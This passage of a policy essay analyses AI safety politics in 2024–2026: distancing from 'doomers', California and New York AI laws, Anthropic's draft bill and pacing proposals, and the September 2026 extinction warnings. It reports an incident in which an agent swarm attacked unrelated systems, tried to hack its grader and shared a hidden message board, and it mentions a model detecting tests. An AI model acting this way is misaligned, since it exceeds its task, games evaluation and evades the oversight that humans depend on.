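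This is a little unfair to Yudkowsky and Soares, since a decade without catastrophe wouldn't count against their prediction if no one had built superintelligence. But audiences tend to forget such conditions, and opponents choose the version of a claim that is easiest to refute. In September 2026, Huang said that 2030 was not going to be the end of the world, but that doesn't rule out a catastrophe in 2040.

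Moderates run the same risk when they attach dates to their claims. Mowshowitz gave less than a 10% chance of Amodei's "powerful AI" arriving by the end of 2027, and worried that people would remember Amodei for a stupid prediction, even though Amodei had carefully written "could" in the essay. It is also as dishonest for someone who believes the chance of catastrophe is 40% to sound relaxed as it is for someone who believes it is 10% to sound certain.

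### Warnings as sales talk

Other critics think any warning of catastrophe from an AI executive advertises the product, so it makes little difference to them whether the executive puts the chance at 5% or 95%. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies hoping for enormous valuations need to sell enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than technology that could end civilisation. He thinks a sincere warning can still help the sale, whether or not the speaker intends it to.

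Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, also declines to guess what executives believe. She complains that talk of extinction lets them avoid discussing the harm AI already does, and that it arrived just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. A moderate who lowers his estimate to sound reasonable doesn't address her complaint, because he is still talking about the future.

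Amodei had already answered the charge of "doom marketing" in June 2026, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). The timing didn't help his case, because Anthropic publicly released a powerful new model, Claude Fable 5, that same week.

The evidence that warnings help sell AI is weak. Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell during the wave of warnings in September, which would be unusual if the warnings were a successful sales pitch. Serazio studied more than seventy television advertisements for AI and found that they promised benefits such as efficiency and empowerment. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, at least a few of the advertisements would probably have used it. Perhaps the warnings work on investors, who care about how powerful AI will become, and not on customers, who want help with everyday tasks.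 Nobody appears to have tested this, though researchers could easily show investors the same company with and without an extinction warning from its chief executive and ask them to value it.

Huang and Serazio also can't both be entirely right, because Huang thinks talk of doom damages the industry and Serazio thinks it helps the industry sell its products. Amodei faces both complaints, and no estimate he could give would satisfy both men. A higher one would sound more irresponsible to Huang and more like advertising to Serazio, and a lower one would still be a warning.

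The charge doesn't fit MIRI well because it sells no AI, although Soares ended his case for courage by asking readers to pre-order the book. Anthropic could reply most convincingly by supporting rules that cost it money and don't hurt its competitors more, including rules about harms that exist now. Hourly reminders from chatbots might not be a good example, but they are closer to what Lennard wants than anything Amodei could say about doomers.

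## Effects on the coalition behind AI safety laws

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and someone who puts it at 90% can both want a law that makes companies publish their safety tests. Critics of distancing worry that once moderates start calling radicals doomers, the two groups will stop cooperating and neither will get the law. People who want AI safeguards have fallen out several times since 2024, mostly over what a bill would do or whose business it would protect, and seldom over how likely catastrophe is.

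### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

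The bill's supporters had very different estimates of the danger. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has given an estimate above 80%. Hinton and Bengio, whose estimates are 20% or less, also supported it. So did Musk, who described the decision as a tough call. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in its favour. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI wanted the federal government to make such rules instead, and warned that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California.

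Anthropic's support was lukewarm. In July 2024 it asked Wiener for amendments, objecting in particular to penalties for companies that hadn't yet caused harm and to a new state agency for advanced models. Wiener made many of the changes. Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain.

Two years later, in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because of what he had seen with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. When a company fixes its safety requirements in advance, the ones that barely matter can take 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. Laws are much harder to rewrite than a company's own rules.

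Amodei's objection to the bill's text doesn't depend on how likely catastrophe is, because a useless requirement is no more useful when the danger is greater. Other such objections can hide a low estimate of the risk, since someone who thinks catastrophe almost impossible will find nearly any compliance cost too high. But Amodei's estimate is 25%, which is higher than Musk's or Bengio's, and both men were more in favor of the bill than he was.

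Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He said he did so because the bill singled out models by their size and cost, ignored whether they were used in risky settings, and so would miss small but dangerous models. A warmer letter from Amodei might have helped, but it is unlikely to have been decisive with Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed. Anthropic's hesitation did weaken the coalition, but it took the form of a list of amendments, which Wiener could accept or reject without anyone having to disown Hendrycks.

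### Disclosure laws in California and New York

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. Wiener drew on the group's report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on the risks of each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. An earlier draft required outside audits, but the final law does not.

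Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The campaign group Encode co-sponsored SB 53, as it had SB 1047. In a reply to critics, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 and was "not the limiting factor" in the bill's strength. Outsiders can't easily check this, because most of the bargaining over a bill happens in private.

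New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, or of causing $1 billion of damage. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hinton and Bengio supported it. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that it was too broad and could endanger smaller companies. State senator Andrew Gounardes, one of its sponsors, replied that he had designed it not to apply to them.

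Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The changes removed the prohibition and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. By then both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Amodei's June essay lists RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass, along with SB 53 and SB 315 in Illinois. That is fair for the final law, but Anthropic had not backed the stronger version because of its wording and fines.

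### How one bill could suit both

Moderates and radicals could both support disclosure because neither had to accept the other's estimate of the risk. People who think the danger is exaggerated and people who think it is underrated can both expect published test results to support their view. Amodei made a version of this argument in June, writing that transparency would produce evidence for designing more precise laws later.

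A common opponent also helped the coalition. In 2025, some Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, without setting federal rules to replace theirs. Amodei attacked the plan in the New York Times, and child-safety groups, state officials from both parties and AI safety campaigners of every degree of pessimism attacked it too. They could oppose it together without agreeing on what they wanted instead. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

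However, a bill acceptable to so many people may not do much. SB 53 requires less than SB 1047 would have, and the final RAISE Act requires less than the original bill. Soares's complaint about annual reports also applies to disclosure laws, but radicals can usually still vote for an inadequate law.

### Calls for a ban

Cooperation is much harder when radicals propose the measure. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and political opponents Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

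Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign the new statement, although all three had signed the 2023 extinction statement. Their estimates can't explain this, since Hinton signed and his estimate is lower than Amodei's. But signing would have meant asking their own companies to give up a goal they were openly pursuing. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI policy, objected instead that the statement was too vague to turn into policy.

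Senator Bernie Sanders tried to. He announced a ban on 3 September 2026, as Walker (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, and unveiled the bill with Representative Greg Casar twenty days later. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would:

- permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence;
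- pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place;
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with a "corporate death penalty";
- commit the United States to seeking similar bans abroad.

The summary defines superintelligence broadly, including systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a wide range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Most writers reserve the word for AI far beyond human ability. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive humans or help design biological weapons. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. Read literally, though, the ban on systems that can deceive humans might cover models already in use, and a moderate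 who shares all of Sanders's fears could still object to that.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, objected on the day of the announcement. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) said that the country needed an AI agency and might need a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but that a permanent, unilateral ban went too far. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had already called for an enforceable deal between the American and Chinese presidents, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Both men rejected the bill without suggesting that its supporters were irrational, so moderates can evidently refuse a radical demand without the language that Amodei used in January.

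Supporters of the ban didn't all share an estimate of the risk either. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in existential catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI said only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Someone who thinks the odds of catastrophe are fairly low could agree with him and still support the ban, if they consider any gamble reckless.

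The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Yet in October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described it as a radical position that was "nevertheless gaining traction".

Democrats disagreed more sharply about preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported in June that they were split between compromise and sweeping regulation, after a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft. That draft became the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk, which many Democrats wanted, but it would also override state laws on frontier AI, and Hashim and Irwin report that many of them thought this made the bill a non-starter.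 A high estimate of catastrophic risk could lead someone to accept preemption to get a federal law quickly, or to reject it to keep every existing safeguard.

### From disclosure to speed limits

Amodei's own proposals for regulation quickly became stricter in 2026. In January he wanted rules to be as light as possible and AI development to slow by a "slight moderation" at most. By June he thought AI companies needed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block any model that failed.

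He also wrote that the earlier requests, such as transparency laws and chip export controls, were "not enough", and had "felt like all that was possible". Greenblatt had suggested in response to the January essay that he separate his judgement of what was enough from his judgement of what was possible. Anyone who used SB 53 to judge how worried Anthropic was in 2025 would have underestimated its concern.

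Amodei distances himself very little in the June essay. He says he warns about jobs to help people prepare, not to be a "prophet of doom", but he doesn't attack people who are more worried than he is. He writes that the public is worried because the risks are real, and hopes for a "broad nonpartisan coalition".

Anthropic released a framework with the details alongside the essay. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that preemption should be "surgical" and leave states free to act on matters such as child safety. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* describes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, meant to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

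In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which was weaker than the framework. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reported that evaluators could certify themselves under the draft. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

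Then, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) published his most demanding proposal so far, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, explains what they involve. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with an employee's access, much as supervisors do in large banks. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a significantly better model to help build the next one. Under pacing, a company could not train or deploy a model above a given capability level unless its safety and security had improved to match.

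Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes what it says about state laws. The table compares the four stages.

| Stage | Who checks models | Power to block a model | Limits on pace | State laws on frontier AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State disclosure laws, 2025 | developers, who publish their methods and results | none | none | these are the state laws | Amodei |
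| Framework, June 2026 | independent evaluators, rated and assigned | the government's | none | federal law overrides them only if at least as strict | The Decoder |
| Leaked draft, October 2026 | evaluators who certify themselves | a federal court's, at the Commerce Department's request | none | federal law overrides them | Hashim |
| Outline, November 2026 | government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | covers internal training as well as release | a wait of 60–90 days, and capability thresholds | states may go further in most areas | Parekh; Mowshowitz |

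### The quarrel over the leaked draft

Anthropic's draft bill caused the worst public falling-out between the company and campaigners who had been its allies on SB 53. The bill would have overridden SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law. FRONTIER would override them too, but Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

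Some of the criticism concerned details that look worse out of context. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) put part of the draft's threshold in its headline. The full threshold was more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, but there they determine what a company has to plan for and report, while in the draft they would have limited when the government could act.

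Hashim thought that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. He also mentioned a less selfish explanation, which is that the Trump administration had already targeted the company, so it had reason to fear officials who could block a model without convincing a judge. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quoted, accepted that motive but still thought it had led to the wrong bill, because Anthropic feared rules against itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone.

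Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, conceded that the draft bill's language on preemption was "not precise enough". The company would revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino also said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill shows Congress what it would settle for.

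Calvin followed up with nine complaints about Anthropic, including $500 billion of computing deals, weaker promises to stop if safety fell behind, a letter to Congress that played down hacking by Claude, and the draft bill. None was about Amodei's treatment of doomers. Amodei thanked him for his scrutiny, admitted that some of the items were mistakes, and listed safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money. The two sides argued about what Anthropic had written and done, without insulting each other.

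Commercial motives also complicate the November outline. When Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slower pace could protect the leader's position, but because Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, it could also let rivals catch up if they were far enough behind to be exempt.

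Anthropic has begun to apply a version of the limit to itself, but it will wait only 14 days, a sixth to a quarter of the time Amodei proposes for the law. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose by about 8% on the morning of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't think the plan would ruin the company, though one morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a share that had just fallen below its initial price.

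### Radical demands or events

If radicals make moderates look reasonable, they might be partly responsible for the growth of Amodei's requests, though he attributes it to events. In June he wrote that evidence of AI's power and its risks had become "undeniable" in the previous few months. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted that April because of its hacking ability. He also cited a "remarkable public backlash" against leaving AI unregulated. In September he added that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

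Amodei has little reason to thank people who want to close his company, so his silence about the radicals doesn't show whether they helped him. Sanders announced his ban nearly three months after Amodei had asked for mandatory testing, so the ban can't have prompted that request. Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the October 2025 statement did come before the request. But in the first real test of their effect, two months after the statement, Hochul weakened RAISE. President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws that same month, and the industry was lobbying hard. These pressures may have hidden a small radical flank effect, but the result shows no sign of a large one.

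Radicals probably helped more by having ideas ready. By early August, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the pessimistic scenario *AI 2027*, had published *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper took its key phrase from an open letter and defined it as moderating when AI above a specified capability is developed, to minimise existential risk. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) appeared the following month. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that new policies have a chance when a pressing problem, a favourable political mood and a worked-out proposal coincide. On that view, the incidents of 2026 were the problem, and people much more worried than Amodei had already done some of the work on the proposal.

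The change between the October draft and the November outline has at least two other plausible causes. Anthropic's allies had just attacked its position on preemption. Democrats, many of whom dislike preemption, had also won both houses of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Either would have given Amodei a good reason to tell Congress that a federal law should set minimum standards that states can exceed.

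He may still benefit from the contrast with Sanders. In the November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and a wait of 60 to 90 days sounds mild next to a permanent ban with prison sentences. But the American protest experiments found no such benefit from radical demands, and nobody has looked for one among members of Congress. A researcher could test for it cheaply by describing the November outline to two groups of legislative staff, after telling only one group about Sanders's bill.

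### An invented balance of gains and losses

Even if distancing drives away some committed supporters, a moderate might gain enough support from everyone else to make up for it. In an invented example, 40% of the public is undecided about AI safeguards and another 10% is strongly committed to them. Distancing raises support for the moderate's bill by 10 percentage points among the undecided and lowers it by 20 points among the committed. For every 100 members of the public, he gains 0.40 × 10 = 4 supporters and loses 0.10 × 20 = 2.

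He gains two supporters overall, but the people he loses may do more for him than the people he gains. A committed supporter might write to legislators, give money and attend hearings, while someone who was recently undecided might only answer a poll. If each committed supporter does as much as *w* ordinary ones, his net gain is 4 − 2*w* ordinary supporters. Distancing therefore helps him only if *w* is below 2. If *w* is 3, he loses the equivalent of two ordinary supporters.

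Researchers have measured some of these quantities, though not for AI:

- **The gain among the undecided.** The protest experiments measured how much moderates gain from having radical neighbours, but not whether they gain more by condemning them than by ignoring them.
- **The size of the committed group.** The Argument's poll gives a rough idea. If the committed are the 6% of voters who put AI among their top two issues, the loss falls to 1.2 people and distancing pays until *w* reaches about 3.3. If they are only the 2% who also expected extinction, the limit is 10.
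- **The loss among the committed.** Nobody has measured it. The Austrian researchers recruited people who weren't activists, so they left out exactly the group in question.
- **The value of a committed supporter.** This is also unknown, and it probably varies with the task. In an election, everyone has one vote. In drafting a bill, a handful of people at an organisation like Encode may matter more than thousands who approve of the result.

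The example also assumes that public support turns directly into law. SB 1047 passed both houses of the California legislature, but the governor vetoed it.

Mowshowitz's reaction to the November outline is a small piece of evidence about how much distancing alienates committed supporters. He thinks Anthropic's standard of safety is "woefully inadequate", and says the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays is the obligatory opening about AI's great potential, one of Amodei's usual ways of showing he is no doomer. But he strongly agrees with Amodei about preemption and about keeping companies legally liable for harm. The distancing lost Amodei some of Mowshowitz's goodwill but, on those two points at least, none of his support. The October draft had lost him both, although no one complained about any remarks on doomers in it.

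## September 2026: senior figures endorse an extinction warning

In September 2026 a little-known researcher said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several senior people in the field publicly agreed with him. This is the closest thing yet to a natural experiment on what happens when moderates endorse an alarming claim instead of disowning it. It is an imperfect one, because some of those who agreed still distanced themselves in other ways, and a lot else happened in the same few weeks.

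### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

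According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear privately. If he is right, the public has been judging the danger partly from statements that company leaders toned down.

Coxon's complaint about the companies was narrower than most headlines suggested. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought their safety work was real but no match for the pressure to compete. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling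 with our lives”*).

His account was stronger evidence of his colleagues' opinions than of any misconduct. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had been at Anthropic for only four months and hadn't seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what competitive pressure would lead it to do later. He had left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Axios warned that such vague claims were "impossible to validate or appraise".

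In the same interview, Coxon called the word "doom" "kind of silly". He had just told more than 100 million people that AI might kill them, but he didn't want to use the doomers' vocabulary.

### Colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

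Hubinger's number wasn't unusual. Amodei had given 25% on stage a year earlier, although for a broader outcome, and Hinton had been saying 10–20% for years. Hubinger stood out for his wording, since "kill all humans" is much clearer than Amodei's "really, really badly". Coxon's charge of softening therefore fits the executives' language better than their estimates, which were already public and high.

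Hubinger then added a qualification, which Fox LA quoted in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He thought the risk from present models was low, as Anthropic's August *Risk Report* had said, but he worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves AI. The two judgements are compatible, and METR reached a similar view of the July models in October. Hubinger gave the 10% first, and it made the headlines. A spokesman trying to sound moderate would probably have opened with the low risk.

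Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That remark supports Coxon's claim about executives more directly than Hubinger's reply does, although outsiders can't check whether it is true.

Paul Christiano issued his warning on 9 September, the day he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. He wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that most people could die. Christiano had already put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023, so Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) overstated the change when it presented the warning as a reversal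 by a man who had long expected AI to advance gradually and turn out safe. The new part was his claim that the risk was very near. He gave no probability this time, and he limited his warning to what he expected "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", as Axios reported.

Hinton, asked about Hubinger's 10% on the BBC, called it "a not unreasonable estimate".

Anthropic was more guarded. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that a company spokesperson told CNBC that Anthropic had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. These remarks neither confirm nor deny that AI might kill everyone. But Anthropic didn't publicly correct Hubinger, and on 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree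 with him."

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei had published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* the day before. It opens, as his essays usually do, with the benefits of AI. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions his father's death and an early-stage cancer that he survived. In January he had accused others of "doomerism", but this introduction mentions it only as an accusation that other people make against Anthropic.

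Amodei says two things convinced him that AI companies must slow down. The first is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. Each improvement then makes the next one come sooner, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He thinks this process could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

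The second is the Hugging Face incident. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to its task, without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" scoring its performance. Nobody was hurt. Amodei argues that the damage was small because the agents had limited ability, and that their ability is growing. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, he thinks every leading company should behave as if this one had happened to it.

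His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company lets in outsiders, such as METR, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei notes that some forms of this are legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
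3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the problem of checking compliance.

He insists that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI development. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, described three chief executives calling for a global slowdown. Agreeing required little of them. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, so a chief executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep racing until they do. An insincere one would behave the same way. OpenAI had told reporters that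 on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

### Why not in 2023?

Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal to pause AI development "made little sense". He asks what anybody would have done with the extra time, since models then couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of serious deception or cyber-attacks. Studying their alignment, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

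There is a good argument for waiting to pause AI development until models are worth studying. Researchers have from then until models become dangerous to learn from them. A six-month pause before this period would delay its start and end equally, leaving its length unchanged, while a six-month pause during it would give researchers six more months.

However, the time could have been used for more than alignment experiments. The 2023 letter's signatories asked companies to agree on shared safety protocols and called for faster work on regulation and auditing. That work doesn't require a dangerous model, and legislators have since had less time than they needed. The argument also depends on people recognising *U* when it arrives and still being able to slow down then, which may be harder once AI is doing much of the research and companies are worth trillions.

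It also doesn't explain why Amodei waited until September 2026. By January, one of his company's models could detect when it was being tested, which is the sort of behaviour he now thinks is worth taking time to study. Yet at the time he would accept only a "slight moderation" of the pace.

### New evidence or a moving boundary

In January Amodei had set two conditions for much stronger action: better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail about the danger to write rules for it. The Hugging Face incident meets a good part of these conditions. It was concrete, and rule-makers can learn from it. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, which Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in August, describes OpenAI training models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board. The company discovered this only after the hack, and outsiders with an employee's access might have noticed sooner.

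The word "imminent" is more doubtful. The agents caused little damage, and the botnet is Amodei's forecast of what more capable agents might do. The forecast is reasonable, but it extrapolates from small failures to a catastrophe, as radicals had done for years. In January he dismissed their case as "a vague conceptual argument". His own argument is less vague because it starts from a real event, but a sceptic could still reject it on the same grounds.

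His September reasoning better fits the condition he set in July 2025, when he said he would want to slow down a lot if capabilities ran well ahead of the means of control. He now wants slower progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

The size of Amodei's request changed too. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If that level is roughly where a swarm could take over the internet, and it is 6 to 12 months away at the current speed, progress would have to slow substantially. Spreading 12 months of progress over 24 means going at half speed, and spreading 6 months over 30 means going at a fifth. The signatories of the 2023 letter had asked for a pause of at least six months, so Amodei now wants a delay at least twice as long as their minimum.

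The evidence got stronger, as his conditions required, but he also changed what he counted as extreme. In January he thought even a substantial slowdown was untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he wanted a substantial slowdown and was willing to try negotiating with those countries, and he considered only a halt too extreme. Someone who proposed his September plan in January would have seemed, by his standards then, to be demanding too much on too little evidence.

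Coxon was still asking for more than Amodei was. In a later post in his thread, he wrote that making AI safe might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". The blogger paddo (2026) concluded in *I Agree With Jacob* that the two men agreed about the danger but disagreed about who should control the technology, and that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". The claim that it changed nothing was premature. METR got much greater access to Anthropic's data for its November review, and the company later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

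### A preference cascade?

Zvi Mowshowitz called the response to Coxon a preference cascade, a rapid shift in which people who had kept a view private voice it because others have begun to. The economist Timur Kuran used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how sensitive such shifts can be. Suppose 100 researchers all privately fear extinction, and each will say so once enough others have. The first needs nobody to go before her, the second needs one person, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first speaks, which prompts the second, and eventually all 100 have spoken. But if the second researcher needs two people to go first instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows, even though their private beliefs are the same as before.

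Earlier warnings had little effect. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Coxon's post had 169 million by 13 September. Paddo thinks the difference was that senior colleagues confirmed Coxon's claim in the replies instead of staying silent.

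But a threshold model can explain almost any outcome afterwards. It would be better to check whether the people who spoke had already held the view and kept it to themselves.

| Speaker | When | What he said | Had he been hiding it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist | 6 September | the moment calls for "extreme caution" | no, he had signed a public letter about pacing in July |
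| Aidan Clark, a research head at OpenAI | hours before Coxon | he wonders "for the first time" if things are moving too fast | no, he describes a new doubt |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | within hours of Coxon | above 10% within a decade | perhaps, since he wrote "we" as if colleagues already agreed |
| Paul Christiano | 9 September | loss of control possible very soon | no, he had published high estimates in 2023 and says recent progress moved him |
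| Geoffrey Hinton | by 10 September | 10% is not unreasonable | no, he had said 10–20% for years |
| Dario Amodei | 12 September | companies must slow down | not about the danger, but perhaps about the remedy |

Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports Clark's post. Clark and Pachocki both spoke before Coxon did, so Coxon can't have prompted them. Most of the others had either said something similar before or had changed their minds. Few of the famous names therefore fit the purest version of the cascade, in which many people suddenly admit to a view they had held in secret. It may fit less prominent staff much better. After Coxon's post, two members of OpenAI's safety staff said they too thought the industry should slow down, and they had quite possibly thought so for months.

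Lichtenberg suggests a less flattering mechanism, which Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. A claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whatever the evidence. He also describes an information cascade, in which people stop weighing their own evidence and copy the crowd. Ten researchers who reveal what they already thought provide ten more or less separate opinions, but only one if they are all copying the first. Copying was probably more common among the general public than among insiders, who were more likely to be revealing views they already held. As Lichtenberg points out, a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's 169 million views are not evidence that he was right.

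### Other explanations

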